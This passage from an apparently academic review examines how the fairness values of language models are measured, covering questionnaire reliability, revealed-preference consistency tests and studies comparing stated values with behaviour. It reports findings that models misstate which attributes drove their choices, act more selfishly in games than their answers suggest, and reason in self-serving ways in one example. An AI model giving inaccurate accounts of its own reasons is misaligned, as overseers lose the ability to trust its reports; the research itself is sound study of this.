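|---|---|---|---|
| One model, with repeated runs | Randomness and earlier answers in the conversation | Mainly that answers in a conversation match each other | Patterns in one model's random variation |
| Each of many models | Differences in training | Models that agree more with one item also agree more with the others | How stated values go together across models |
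| Each persona played by one model | Descriptions the researcher supplies | The model plays each character consistently | How the model links traits in the characters |

With a single model, it is better to report the answer to each item, and how much it varies across runs and wordings, than to report alpha. If four equality items average 4.2, 4.1, 4.3 and 1.8, the averages alone show that the fourth is inconsistent with the other three.

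Treating each model as a respondent is closest to how a human survey works, but there are few models and many are related. If 40 models come from eight families of five, and answers from models in the same family correlate at 0.5, the standard correction for clustered samples leaves the equivalent of about 13 independent respondents. Even with 40 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.3 between two items would be consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.56. The results also describe differences between models, so they can't show that any one model has four separate values.

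A researcher can use personas to create as many respondents as they want, but the choice of characters can determine the result. Suppose 50 characters are committed egalitarians and 50 believe firmly in rewarding effort. If the model gives each character's favoured principle a 5 and the other a 1, equality and desert will have a correlation of −1, whereas correlations between the equality and desert items ranged from −0.28 to 0.14 among the German employees. The perfect negative correlation would come from the list of characters, and a different list would produce a different factor structure.

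### Two studies with good statistics

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 on 13 statements about product recommendations on Amazon. The statements measure how useful and easy to use people find the recommendations, and whether they intend to keep buying. The study concerns attitudes to technology rather than values, but its method could easily be applied to fairness.

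Changing the temperature produced too little variation for the statistics, so Li and colleagues began each run with a randomly chosen statement and assigned it a random answer. The model then answered the other statements in random order, with all the earlier answers in its prompt, and always gave its most probable answer. Each model completed 500 runs, and 248 people answered the same statements.

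GPT-4o's alphas were between 0.91 and 0.96, higher than the human figures of 0.83 to 0.86. LLaMA-2's alpha for intention to buy was only 0.41. In all four models, each group of items was more closely related to its own factor than to the other factors, which meets a standard test of discriminant validity.

These high alphas are hard to read as evidence of attitudes. The runs differed only in the random starting answer and the order of the statements, so the alphas show how a model continues a profile that someone else began. The imaginary program above would score even higher. A model has to know which statements belong together to complete a profile sensibly, and Li and colleagues describe what they are testing as psychological reasoning. That is a real ability, but it is different from holding the attitude.

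The relationships between the factors also differed from the human ones. Among people, ease of use predicted intention to buy much better than usefulness did (coefficients of 0.65 and 0.22). In all four models, usefulness was the better predictor (for GPT-4o, 0.46 compared with 0.30 for ease of use). Li and colleagues counted this as agreement because all the coefficients were positive and statistically significant. Their test of "predictive validity" also used some questionnaire answers to predict others, rather than to predict behaviour outside the questionnaire.

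*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) used personas instead. The study adapted the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements. It combined 100 short biographies with sentences describing a psychological trait at one of three levels, such as, for the depression scale, a gloomy view of one's own prospects. With 15 traits, this produced 4,500 profiles per model. The model received each statement separately, so earlier answers couldn't affect later ones.

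Most models had alphas of around 0.8, similar to those of people. In tests with large Qwen-2 and LLaMA-3 models, a sentence strongly expressing a trait moved the score in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time. The questionnaire's built-in scale for catching indiscriminate agreement flagged Falcon-7B, which answered "true" to 96% of the statements. Vasiliuk and colleagues also cite earlier work, including a study by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, as evidence that personality tests can be reliable and valid for larger models.

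This design is stronger because it changes the trait and checks whether the score changes with it, as Borsboom and colleagues' account of validity requires. But the trait belongs to the character in the prompt. A similar study of fairness could describe people who care about need to different degrees and check whether the need scores rise with the described level of care. Success would show that the items can measure a described value, which is worth knowing before using them. It wouldn't show the model's own position when the prompt describes no one.

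### Why other studies find a poor structure

Lin's review describes less favourable results. Studies by Peereboom and colleagues and by Sühr and colleagues ran confirmatory factor analyses of models' answers to personality questionnaires, and the structures found in people fitted those answers poorly. Peereboom and colleagues described the representations behind the models' answers as "widely arbitrary and vastly different to humans". Models' answers to traditional values questionnaires have also produced correlations that contradict the theory behind the questionnaires.

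The favourable and unfavourable results can both be correct, because a high alpha doesn't show that the items measure the intended factors. Suppose a model is more inclined to agree with everything in some runs than in others, and all eight justice items correlate at 0.8 as a result. Each two-item scale then has a high alpha of 0.89, but the equality items correlate with the entitlement items as strongly as with each other. A confirmatory analysis would reject four separate factors, since a single factor, the tendency to agree, explains all the correlations.

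The studies also differ in what varies between their respondents. Random starting answers, written personas and changes of wording each produce their own pattern of correlations. The factors found in people's answers came from differences in upbringing and experience instead, so we have no strong reason to expect a model's answers to have the same structure. Neither a match nor a mismatch would therefore prove whether a model has values.

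Familiar wording may help explain the good results. Lin notes that models' answers can form stable factors on well-known questionnaires but lose them when the prompts use less familiar wording. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that models answered less consistently when the researchers disguised what the items measured.

Sometimes the rating format is the problem. Lin describes a study in which Ye and colleagues inferred values from models' free-form writing instead of ratings, and largely recovered the arrangement of values that psychologists find in people. To do the same for fairness, a researcher could ask a model for a page of advice on dividing an inheritance and code which principles the advice uses. If the principles separate in the advice but not in the ratings, the rating format is the more likely problem.

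### Why good statistics do not settle the meaning

Lin argues that even if a model passed every test described so far, researchers would still not know what its score refers to. He compares this to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water. The reading is steady, but only because the thermometer has reached the top of its range. Similarly, a model may endorse "I worry about the future" with perfect consistency, but anxiety in people presupposes a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that models have either.

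Lin's dual-validity framework combines two sets of requirements. The first, from psychometrics, concerns what a score means. The second, from experimental research, concerns whether a change in the score has the cause the researcher claims. Both apply when the same output serves as a measurement and as the result of an experiment. In one study that Lin criticises, researchers questioned simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and simulated Americans in English, so the language could have caused any difference between the groups. If a model scored higher for need as a German persona answering in German than as a British one answering in English, the researcher would have to test all four combinations of nationality and language to separate their effects.

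The evidence a study needs also depends on its claim. Lin's categories apply to fairness as follows.

- A researcher who uses a model to sort people's comments into need, desert and equality has to show that the sorting is accurate and reliable.
- A researcher who claims that the model itself favours need also has to show that the score reflects such a preference and not, say, a tendency to agree.
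- A researcher who uses the model to simulate German voters has to match the spread of real German answers, and to show that the match survives changes of wording.
- A researcher who wants to explain how people think about need has to show that the model's internal processes resemble theirs in the relevant way.

Lin recommends that researchers develop computational analogues of psychological concepts, which keep the role a concept plays in a theory without assuming a human mechanism. For need, the analogue might be a tendency to give more weight to whoever lacks necessities. This tendency would be lasting and hold across formats and topics, though further training could strengthen or weaken it. Need may be easier to adapt from people to models than anxiety, since comparing two divisions doesn't require a body or the capacity for fear. But Lin's main point still applies, because an alpha of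 0.9 could result from a preference for meeting needs, a learned phrase about the needy, or a model continuing whatever pattern it finds in the prompt.

### Consistency between budget choices

Economists can test whether a single respondent is consistent by using choices on budget lines like those described earlier. The test needs only one respondent, so it avoids the sampling problem. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes evaluating language models with such tests because a researcher can run them without knowing any correct answers.

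If a respondent picks one division when the budget also allowed another, the respondent must rank the chosen one at least as high. If the other division would have left tokens over, the respondent must rank the chosen one strictly higher, assuming that more money for Ana and Ben is better. The generalised axiom of revealed preference requires that these rankings never contradict each other, either directly or through a chain of choices. According to a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, choices satisfy this axiom if and only if some fixed objective that rises with each person's amount could have produced them all.

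Suppose a respondent has 60 tokens. In the first question, giving Ana a dollar takes one token and giving Ben a dollar takes two, and the respondent gives Ana $10 and Ben $25. In the second, giving Ana a dollar takes two tokens and giving Ben a dollar takes one, and the respondent gives Ana $25 and Ben $10. Each choice uses all 60 tokens, because 10 × 1 + 25 × 2 = 60 and 25 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 60.

In the first question, the respondent chose $10 for Ana and $25 for Ben. At that question's prices, $25 for Ana and $10 for Ben would have cost 25 × 1 + 10 × 2 = 45 tokens, leaving 15 tokens to give away. The respondent turned that division down, so it must strictly prefer the one it chose. In the second question, it chose $25 for Ana and $10 for Ben, although $10 for Ana and $25 for Ben would have cost 10 × 2 + 25 × 1 = 45 tokens, so it must also strictly prefer the reverse. These preferences contradict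 each other, so no fixed ranking of the divisions can produce both answers.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious such a contradiction is. The researcher picks a number *e* between 0 and 1, and counts a rejected division as affordable only if it cost no more than *e* times the budget. Both rejected divisions cost 45 tokens out of a budget of 60. The contradiction disappears once *e* falls below 45/60, because neither division then counts as affordable. The index is this threshold, 0.75. Roughly, the choices fit a fixed objective only if we let the respondent waste a quarter of the budget.

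Round numbers can produce a contradiction that the index does not detect. Suppose a respondent with 60 tokens faces the first question's prices and picks $40 for Ana and $10 for Ben. With 50 tokens and a price of one token each, it picks $45 and $5. The first choice shows that it strictly prefers $40 and $10 to $45 and $5, which cost only 55 tokens. The second shows that it considers $45 and $5 at least as good, since $40 and $10 cost exactly 50. These choices conflict, but the index is 1 because shrinking the second budget by any amount makes $40 and $10 unaffordable. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties.

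Models do well on this test. Wang and colleagues gave each model their 25 questions about sharing points 100 times, and the average index was between 0.968 and 0.999, compared with 0.860 to 0.967 in similar experiments with people. Random choices scored significantly lower than every model, so the test could detect careless answers. But each model had access to its earlier choices, which may have helped it stay consistent. Putting all 25 questions in one prompt reduced the index for the two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Asking each question in a new conversation would be a stricter test. Andrews also suggests that dividing among more than two options would make contradictions easier to find.

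A respondent can have a low index without being confused. The respondent in the first example gave more to whoever was expensive to help. If it took a high cost as a sign of disability, it may have been applying a principle of need, with an objective that changed with the apparent facts. The researcher should give a reason for the costs that rules this out, such as a bank fee.

A high index leaves the principle open. The table shows five respondents who answer the same two questions.

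| Respondent | Ana and Ben get, when Ben's dollars cost double | Ana and Ben get, when Ana's dollars cost double | Efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives equal amounts | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 1 |
| Maximises the product of the amounts | 30, 15 | 15, 30 | 1 |
| Wants the greatest total | 60, 0 | 0, 60 | 1 |
| Gives Ana everything | 60, 0 | 30, 0 | 1 |
| Gives more to the person who costs more | 10, 25 | 25, 10 | 0.75 |

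The first four respondents are perfectly consistent but have almost nothing else in common, and the one who gives Ana everything isn't impartial. A researcher has to look at the divisions themselves to tell these respondents apart, and even those can leave the motive unclear. By Afriat's theorem, any choices that pass the test also fit an objective under which more for either person is always better. The test therefore can't identify a respondent who values equality so much that they would refuse a free gain for Ana.

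## Comparing stated values with what models do

A model can give perfectly consistent answers to a fairness questionnaire and still divide resources differently from what those answers suggest when it carries out a task. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts behaviour outside the questionnaire. Some researchers test the related property of ecological validity, which is how well a score matches behaviour in realistic settings.

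### Does a stated value have to predict behaviour?

A weak link to behaviour arguably doesn't disqualify a values questionnaire. The Polish students who pushed their partner's pay below the level they had called fair may have reported their standard of fairness quite accurately and then failed to live up to it. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), Huang, Qin and colleagues compared questionnaire answers with decisions in scenarios based on requests for advice on Reddit. The correlation between stated and enacted values was only 0.4 for 55 people and 0.3 for ten models. Rejecting questionnaires because they correlate weakly with behaviour would also rule out many that psychologists use with people.

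Sometimes the stated value is what matters in practice. When a user asks a chatbot how to split an inheritance fairly, the answer may influence what the family does.

The comparison with people is limited because the Polish students could gain money by breaking their own rule. A model has no such incentive, so if its decisions depart from its answers, there must be another cause, such as a change in wording or a failure to recognize that the decision involves fairness.

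Predictive validity matters most when someone uses a score to decide whether to deploy a model. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, argue that a test has fundamentally limited use if its results don't match what a model does. Suppose a city council picks a model to draft its housing allocations because the model scored high on prioritizing need. If the score doesn't predict how the model allocates housing, the council has learned nothing useful from it and may check the drafts less carefully than it would have without the score.

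The claim also determines which behaviour, if any, the researcher needs to observe.

| Claim about a model | Behaviour that would test it |
|---|---|
| It says that housing should go to those in greatest need | None, beyond stable answers to the question |
| It will advise people to allocate by need | Its replies to users who describe particular cases |
| It will allocate by need when put in charge | The allocations it makes in delegated tasks |
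| It will work harder when the result helps those in need | The quality of its work when such a result depends on it |

The last claim is much stronger than the others, and a model could fail a test of it while passing tests of the others. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. A ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted 94.4% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated Chinese texts. In the prompt, the researchers told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

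Other language models judged the work without knowing about the outcomes. They preferred the version written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models that wrote the work could do better, since the judges preferred the version written with an added plea for effort 76.8% of the time. Attaching a harmful outcome made the work worse than offering no outcome.

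The rankings can still be meaningful despite this result. A conscientious translator may care more about one charity than another and still translate equally well for both. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Effort may also depend somewhat on outcomes. In *Value Leakage* (2026), when a task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money.

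### Three questionnaires and three everyday tasks

Jung and colleagues tested 17 models, from the small Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three questionnaires that psychologists designed for people. They paired each questionnaire with a task that resembles ordinary use of the models.

| Questionnaire | Task | Behaviour that counted as a match for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (22 items) | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | Using words such as "warm" more for women and "talented" more for men |
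| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale (8 items) | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities to white and Black users | Sending white users to better-off neighbourhoods |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire (30 items) | Give advice on 227 dilemmas | Advising the action that upholds care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity |

The researchers put each questionnaire item in a separate prompt and ran everything five times. To test reliability, they reworded the items, reversed the order of the answer options, and replaced the colon at the end of the prompt with a question mark.

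Most models were about as consistent across the two wordings as 144 Americans who answered both. This standard was lenient, because a model failed only if it would have been an outlier among people. Gemma 3 12B passed even though it gave the same answer to only 41% of the reworded morality items.

Reversing the order of the options changed more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated its answer on 19% of the sexism items, close to the roughly 17% expected from picking at random among the six options. On the racism scale, Gemma 3 1B changed every answer after the reversal but none after the change of punctuation, as would a model that always picked the first option. On the morality questionnaire, even the most consistent model changed 28% of its answers.

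The correlations between questionnaires matched theoretical predictions. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (0.47). Models that endorsed authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need protection (0.43), and models that endorsed fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). These figures are imprecise because they come from only 17 models. The correlation between fairness and hostile sexism, for example, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.1.

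In Jung and colleagues' study, questionnaire scores did not predict behaviour. Across 16 models, after a seventeenth, Centaur, was dropped for not following the task instructions, every correlation between a questionnaire and its task was either weakly positive or negative. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but used many words about warmth and kindness in reference letters for women.

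Model size may explain part of the negative correlation for racism. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap between the neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users grew steadily with size, from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest, on an index that combines income, rent, unemployment and similar figures. Larger models probably contain more information about which neighbourhoods are rich and which opinions people condemn. Size could then widen the gap and lower the questionnaire score even if neither affected the other. The questionnaire would still be a poor guide for choosing a model.

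Jung and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the mismatch. Blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not, and agree–disagree scales may distort the answers.

### How far this bears on distributive values

Only six of the 30 morality items concern fairness, and most of those are about rights, justice or unequal treatment in general. The only item clearly about who gets what concerns whether it is wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money and poor children inherit nothing. Jung and colleagues note that the theory behind the questionnaire has since split fairness into equality and proportionality, but they used the older questionnaire because most research on models does. Someone who wants equal pay and someone who wants pay to match work could therefore get the same score.

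The matching task has even less to do with distribution. In one fairness dilemma, which doesn't involve dividing anything, a company must decide whether to release a software upgrade that makes older products obsolete, and the "fair" answer is not to release it.

The models' advice also varied too little for a questionnaire to be much help in identifying the fairest model. Each model gave the fair advice in 59% to 71% of the 43 dilemmas, so the highest and lowest scores differed by only about five dilemmas. Huang and colleagues found even less variation in their scenarios, where ten models' decisions correlated almost perfectly with one another, while people's decisions varied enormously.

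So the study offers almost no direct evidence about need, equality or desert, but it is relevant to how researchers validate a fairness questionnaire. Acceptable answers to reworded items and sensible correlations with other questionnaires did not carry over to behaviour for any of the study's three topics. A fairness scale with only that kind of support could easily fail in the same way.

### Fifteen choice instruments and three games

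In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied choices much closer to distributive values. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 15 instruments in which a model chooses between outcomes for itself, another person and the environment. Ten were established tests from economics and psychology, including budget lines, and five were new.

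The same models then played three games with a partner. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, the number is how many tokens to contribute. Each contributed token costs the contributor something but raises the two players' combined earnings.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they kept if their contributions don't reach a threshold.
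- In the common-pool game, the number is how much effort to put into drawing on a shared stock, which can collapse if they take too much.

The games lasted one to five rounds. The partner was a script, and the prompt included the rule the script followed. Each game also had effects on the environment, which the prompt listed separately from the tokens.

To compare the two settings, Abels and colleagues described both with the same formula. Apart from a constant, the value of an outcome is

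*m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *vE*,

where *X* is the model's own earnings, *Y* is the partner's and *E* is the environmental result. The weights *m*, *q* and *v* apply to earnings, inequality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. The number *a* is the partner's share of the weight on earnings, so a selfish player has an *a* of 0, and one who counts both players equally has an *a* of 0.5.

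The table shows what they found when the prompt gave the model no personality.

| Weight | Fifteen instruments | Three games |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the weight on earnings (*a*) | About half | Close to zero |
| Inequality (*q*) | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Environment (*v*) | High | Lower, and close to zero in the common-pool game |

The models' answers to the questionnaires seemed to favor the largest combined earnings, regardless of who received them, but their choices in the games seemed aimed almost entirely at increasing their own earnings.

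The low weight on inequality also suggests that the models don't follow maximin. With two players, as shown earlier, maximin gives the total and the gap equal weight. If we ignore the environment, a maximin player therefore has an *a* of 0.5, an *m* of 2/3 and a *q* of 1/3. None of the models came close to these values in either setting.

The method can detect such concerns when they are strong. Abels and colleagues also gave the models written personas with different priorities. Personas that cared only about reducing inequality had an average *q* of 0.98 in the games, and those that cared only about the partner's earnings had an average *a* of 0.93. Moderate concerns were harder to measure. Personas with a *q* of −0.5, a moderate liking for inequality, averaged −0.27 in the games. A mild dislike of inequality might therefore also look weaker than it is.

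### Separating preferences from noise and short-sightedness

A low contribution could come from indifference to the partner, but also from a random choice or a failure to think about later rounds. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the weights together with several kinds of imperfect decision-making. In their model, the probability of choosing an action is

(1 − ε)[(1 − ω)*p*(far) + ω*p*(near)] + ε/11.

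Here *p*(far) is the probability of the action when the player considers all remaining rounds, and *p*(near) is its probability when the player considers only the current round. ω is how often the player is short-sighted, and ε is how often it picks one of the 11 actions at random.

Even without such lapses, the player doesn't always pick the best action. The odds of choosing one action over another are exp(β*d*), where *d* is the difference in their value and β is the player's precision. If β is 20 and one action is better by 0.1, the odds of choosing it are about 7 to 1. Two more parameters allow the player to give less weight to later rounds and to repeat its previous action out of habit.

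The experiment had to provide data that could distinguish these explanations. Each model played 100 scenarios of each game ten times. If a model contributes nothing in nearly every repetition of a scenario, randomness is a poor explanation. Each model also played 400 other scenarios once, with different partners, starting amounts and numbers of rounds, so that selfishness and concern for the partner would often favour different actions.

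Abels and colleagues used the weights from the 15 instruments to predict the models' choices in the last round of each game. In all three games, every model earned more for itself than predicted. Short-sightedness can't explain the whole gap between stated values and choices, because a model in the last round has no future rounds to plan for.

The models' behaviour in a game was predictable, but more from their behaviour in other games than from the instruments. Weights and other parameters estimated from one game predicted choices in another about as well as assuming that the model followed its persona's instructions perfectly, and often better.

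Abels and colleagues acknowledge that this separation of preferences from errors may still not be unique, because different combinations of the two can produce similar choices. They also tested only one wording of each game.

### Why a game may be an unfair test of a principle

In a game, the same principle can require opposite actions depending on what the partner does. Suppose that in one round of the public goods game each player starts with 10 tokens, and each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives the partner 0.8. If neither player contributes, both end up with 10. If the partner contributes all 10 tokens and the model contributes none, the model ends up with 18 and the partner with 6. If both contribute everything, each ends up with 14.

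| What the player cares about | Contribution if the partner gives 0 | Contribution if the partner gives 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | 0 | 0 |
| Equality | 0 | 10 |
| Maximin | 0 | 10 |
| Greatest total | 10 | 10 |

When the partner gives nothing, an egalitarian behaves exactly like a selfish player, so a study that used only uncooperative partners could not distinguish the two. Abels and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the partner's rule, but many simpler studies only count how often a model cooperates.

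Generous behaviour can be equally misleading. In the common-pool game, a selfish player with foresight takes less because crowding and a shrinking stock would reduce its own earnings. A model that doesn't know what rule a real partner follows may contribute because it expects the partner to contribute in return.

Other features of these games make them a poor test of how a model would divide things among other people. The model is a player with its own earnings, not an impartial spectator, and people who play games usually try to score well. A model might also ignore the earnings of a partner it knows is a script. The outcomes included no facts about work or need, so the model could not apply principles based on those facts.

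The gap that Abels and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that the instruments don't predict how these models play such games. It is much weaker evidence of how the models would allocate a payroll or a clinic's budget.

### Studies of stated and revealed preferences

Many studies that compare stated with revealed preferences, including *Alignment Revisited*, measure both by asking the model questions. *Alignment Revisited* defines deviation as the difference between how often a model chose a principle in 11 wordings of a general question and how often it chose the matching option in specific scenarios. If a model supports pay by contribution in 10 of 11 wordings but in only half of the scenarios, the deviation is about 0.41.

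For equality and fairness, the average deviation was 0.203 for GPT-4.1 and 0.248 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 0.371 and 0.355 across all topics. Models may therefore be more consistent about fairness than about some other topics. But the study had only 23 scenarios for its five fairness principles, or about five each, so one different answer changes a principle's result by roughly 0.2, about as much as the average deviation for fairness.

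The two questions can also easily concern different things, as one example shows. GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should be paid according to their contribution. Asked why a colleague who contributed 5% less than others insisted on equal bonuses, it answered that he wanted to maximise his pay. When the prompt made the model the employee who contributed less, it answered that performance is hard to measure. The study counts this as a departure from the principle, but the question in the scenario was about motives, not about what anyone should be paid. The change looks more like self-serving reasoning than a new view of fair pay.

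The study also left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions. Mahajan and colleagues showed that whether a study allows neutral answers can change the size of the gap.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether language models accurately report what drives their choices. Models from four families chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes (for drugs, these were efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them). A logit model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. After each choice, the language model named one attribute as having mattered most, and this was the attribute with the largest estimated influence only 61.0% of the time.

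Close trade-offs account for some of these mismatches. When one attribute had far more influence than the others, the models named the wrong attribute only 11% of the time. But the estimates did capture something missing from the models' explanations. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, removing the attribute with the largest estimated influence changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for removing the attribute the model had named.

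The same method would work for fairness, where the attributes could be the total, the lowest share, the gap and how well pay matches work. A model might write that it put the worst-off person first even though its choices mostly followed the total. Freedman and Toni interpret their results through the philosophical view that having a belief consists of having stable patterns of behaviour. On that view, the model's explanation and its choices are both evidence of what it values, and neither automatically overrides the other.

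Other studies find gaps when they move from short answers to longer text. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found that six models' stated values matched their choices of actions poorly, and that the mismatch varied by value, culture and topic. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with the dialogue they wrote for 4,941 scenarios and found a gap that remained even when the models reasoned explicitly. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced the gap more reliably than intervening in the reasoning did.

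Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, ranked the values of five small open models from their short answers to everyday dilemmas, and again from the order of the arguments in longer answers. The two rankings correlated only weakly. Rankings from long answers with 5 arguments also agreed rather poorly with those from long answers with 10 or 20. No questionnaire can predict two samples of a model's behaviour well if the samples disagree with each other.

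*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares stated values with behaviour more directly. It presented the same conflicts between values to four models as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out with software tools, and each model's priorities differed between the two formats. In the full study, 14 models worked on 4,335 such tasks. Their behaviour also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. A questionnaire given to the model alone may therefore miss influences on how the whole system behaves.

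### The same problem as a question and as a job

A fair comparison would give the same model the same allocation problem and change only how the model encounters it. Han and colleagues also kept their problems fixed, but they compared human judges with model judges.

Suppose a home-care agency has three possible schedules for next month. They cost the same, but the total hours of care differ because some involve more travel. The three clients have equal needs, and each wants as many hours as possible.

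| Schedule | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Total | Principle that ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 | Equality |
| Blue | 70 | 50 | 45 | 165 | Maximin |
| Green | 130 | 50 | 20 | 200 | Greatest total |

The researcher can turn this question into a job in small steps. The last column gives invented results for 100 problems of this kind.

| Version | What the model receives | Picks the maximin schedule |
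|---|---|---|
| Judgement | The table of hours, and the question of which schedule is fairest | 88% |
| Recommendation | The same table, and the question of which schedule the agency should use | 84% |
| Decision | The same table, and a manager's request to choose a schedule and send it out | 81% |
| Delegated task | A folder with three draft schedules, and a request to publish one, confirm the carers' leave and order supplies | 45% |
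| Open task | The clients' addresses and the carers' availability, and a request to write and publish a schedule | 43% |

The five rows show that the model's choices barely changed until the hours were in a folder and nobody drew attention to the decision. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would show a large gap without explaining it. Dong and colleagues likewise kept the conflict between values implicit in their tasks, because such conflicts are rarely explicit in real requests. The open task also requires the model to find a good schedule, so the researcher should check that it can find the maximin schedule when told to.

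The record of the model's actions can help explain the drop. Dong and colleagues scored what an agent paid attention to, how it interpreted the information and what it did. If the model published a draft without looking at the clients' hours, it may still hold the principle it stated and not have noticed that it applied. The researcher could rerun the task with an instruction to check each client's hours, without mentioning fairness. If the model then returns to the maximin schedule, inattention was probably the cause. If it reads the hours and still publishes the green schedule, that is stronger evidence that it does not hold the principle.

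Some studies already contain half of this design. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a model repeatedly assigns work to smaller language models and has to balance efficiency against fairness, much as in the simulated company described earlier. The model might treat people differently, however. To test predictive validity, a researcher would also need to ask the same model which of the possible assignments is fairest.

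The analysis should compare answers and actions problem by problem. Suppose a model picks the maximin schedule in 80% of the questions and 70% of the tasks. If its answers and actions were statistically independent across problems, they would still agree 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). Agreement of 62% would therefore mean that the questionnaire measured at most a general leaning toward maximin.

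The researcher should also run each task twice, because a questionnaire is unlikely to predict the model's actions much better than a second run does. People who schedule home care could also do the judgement and delegated versions. If their schedules depart from their answers about as often as the model's do, the gap doesn't disqualify the model's answers as a record of its stated values, though the agency would still need to check the model's schedules.
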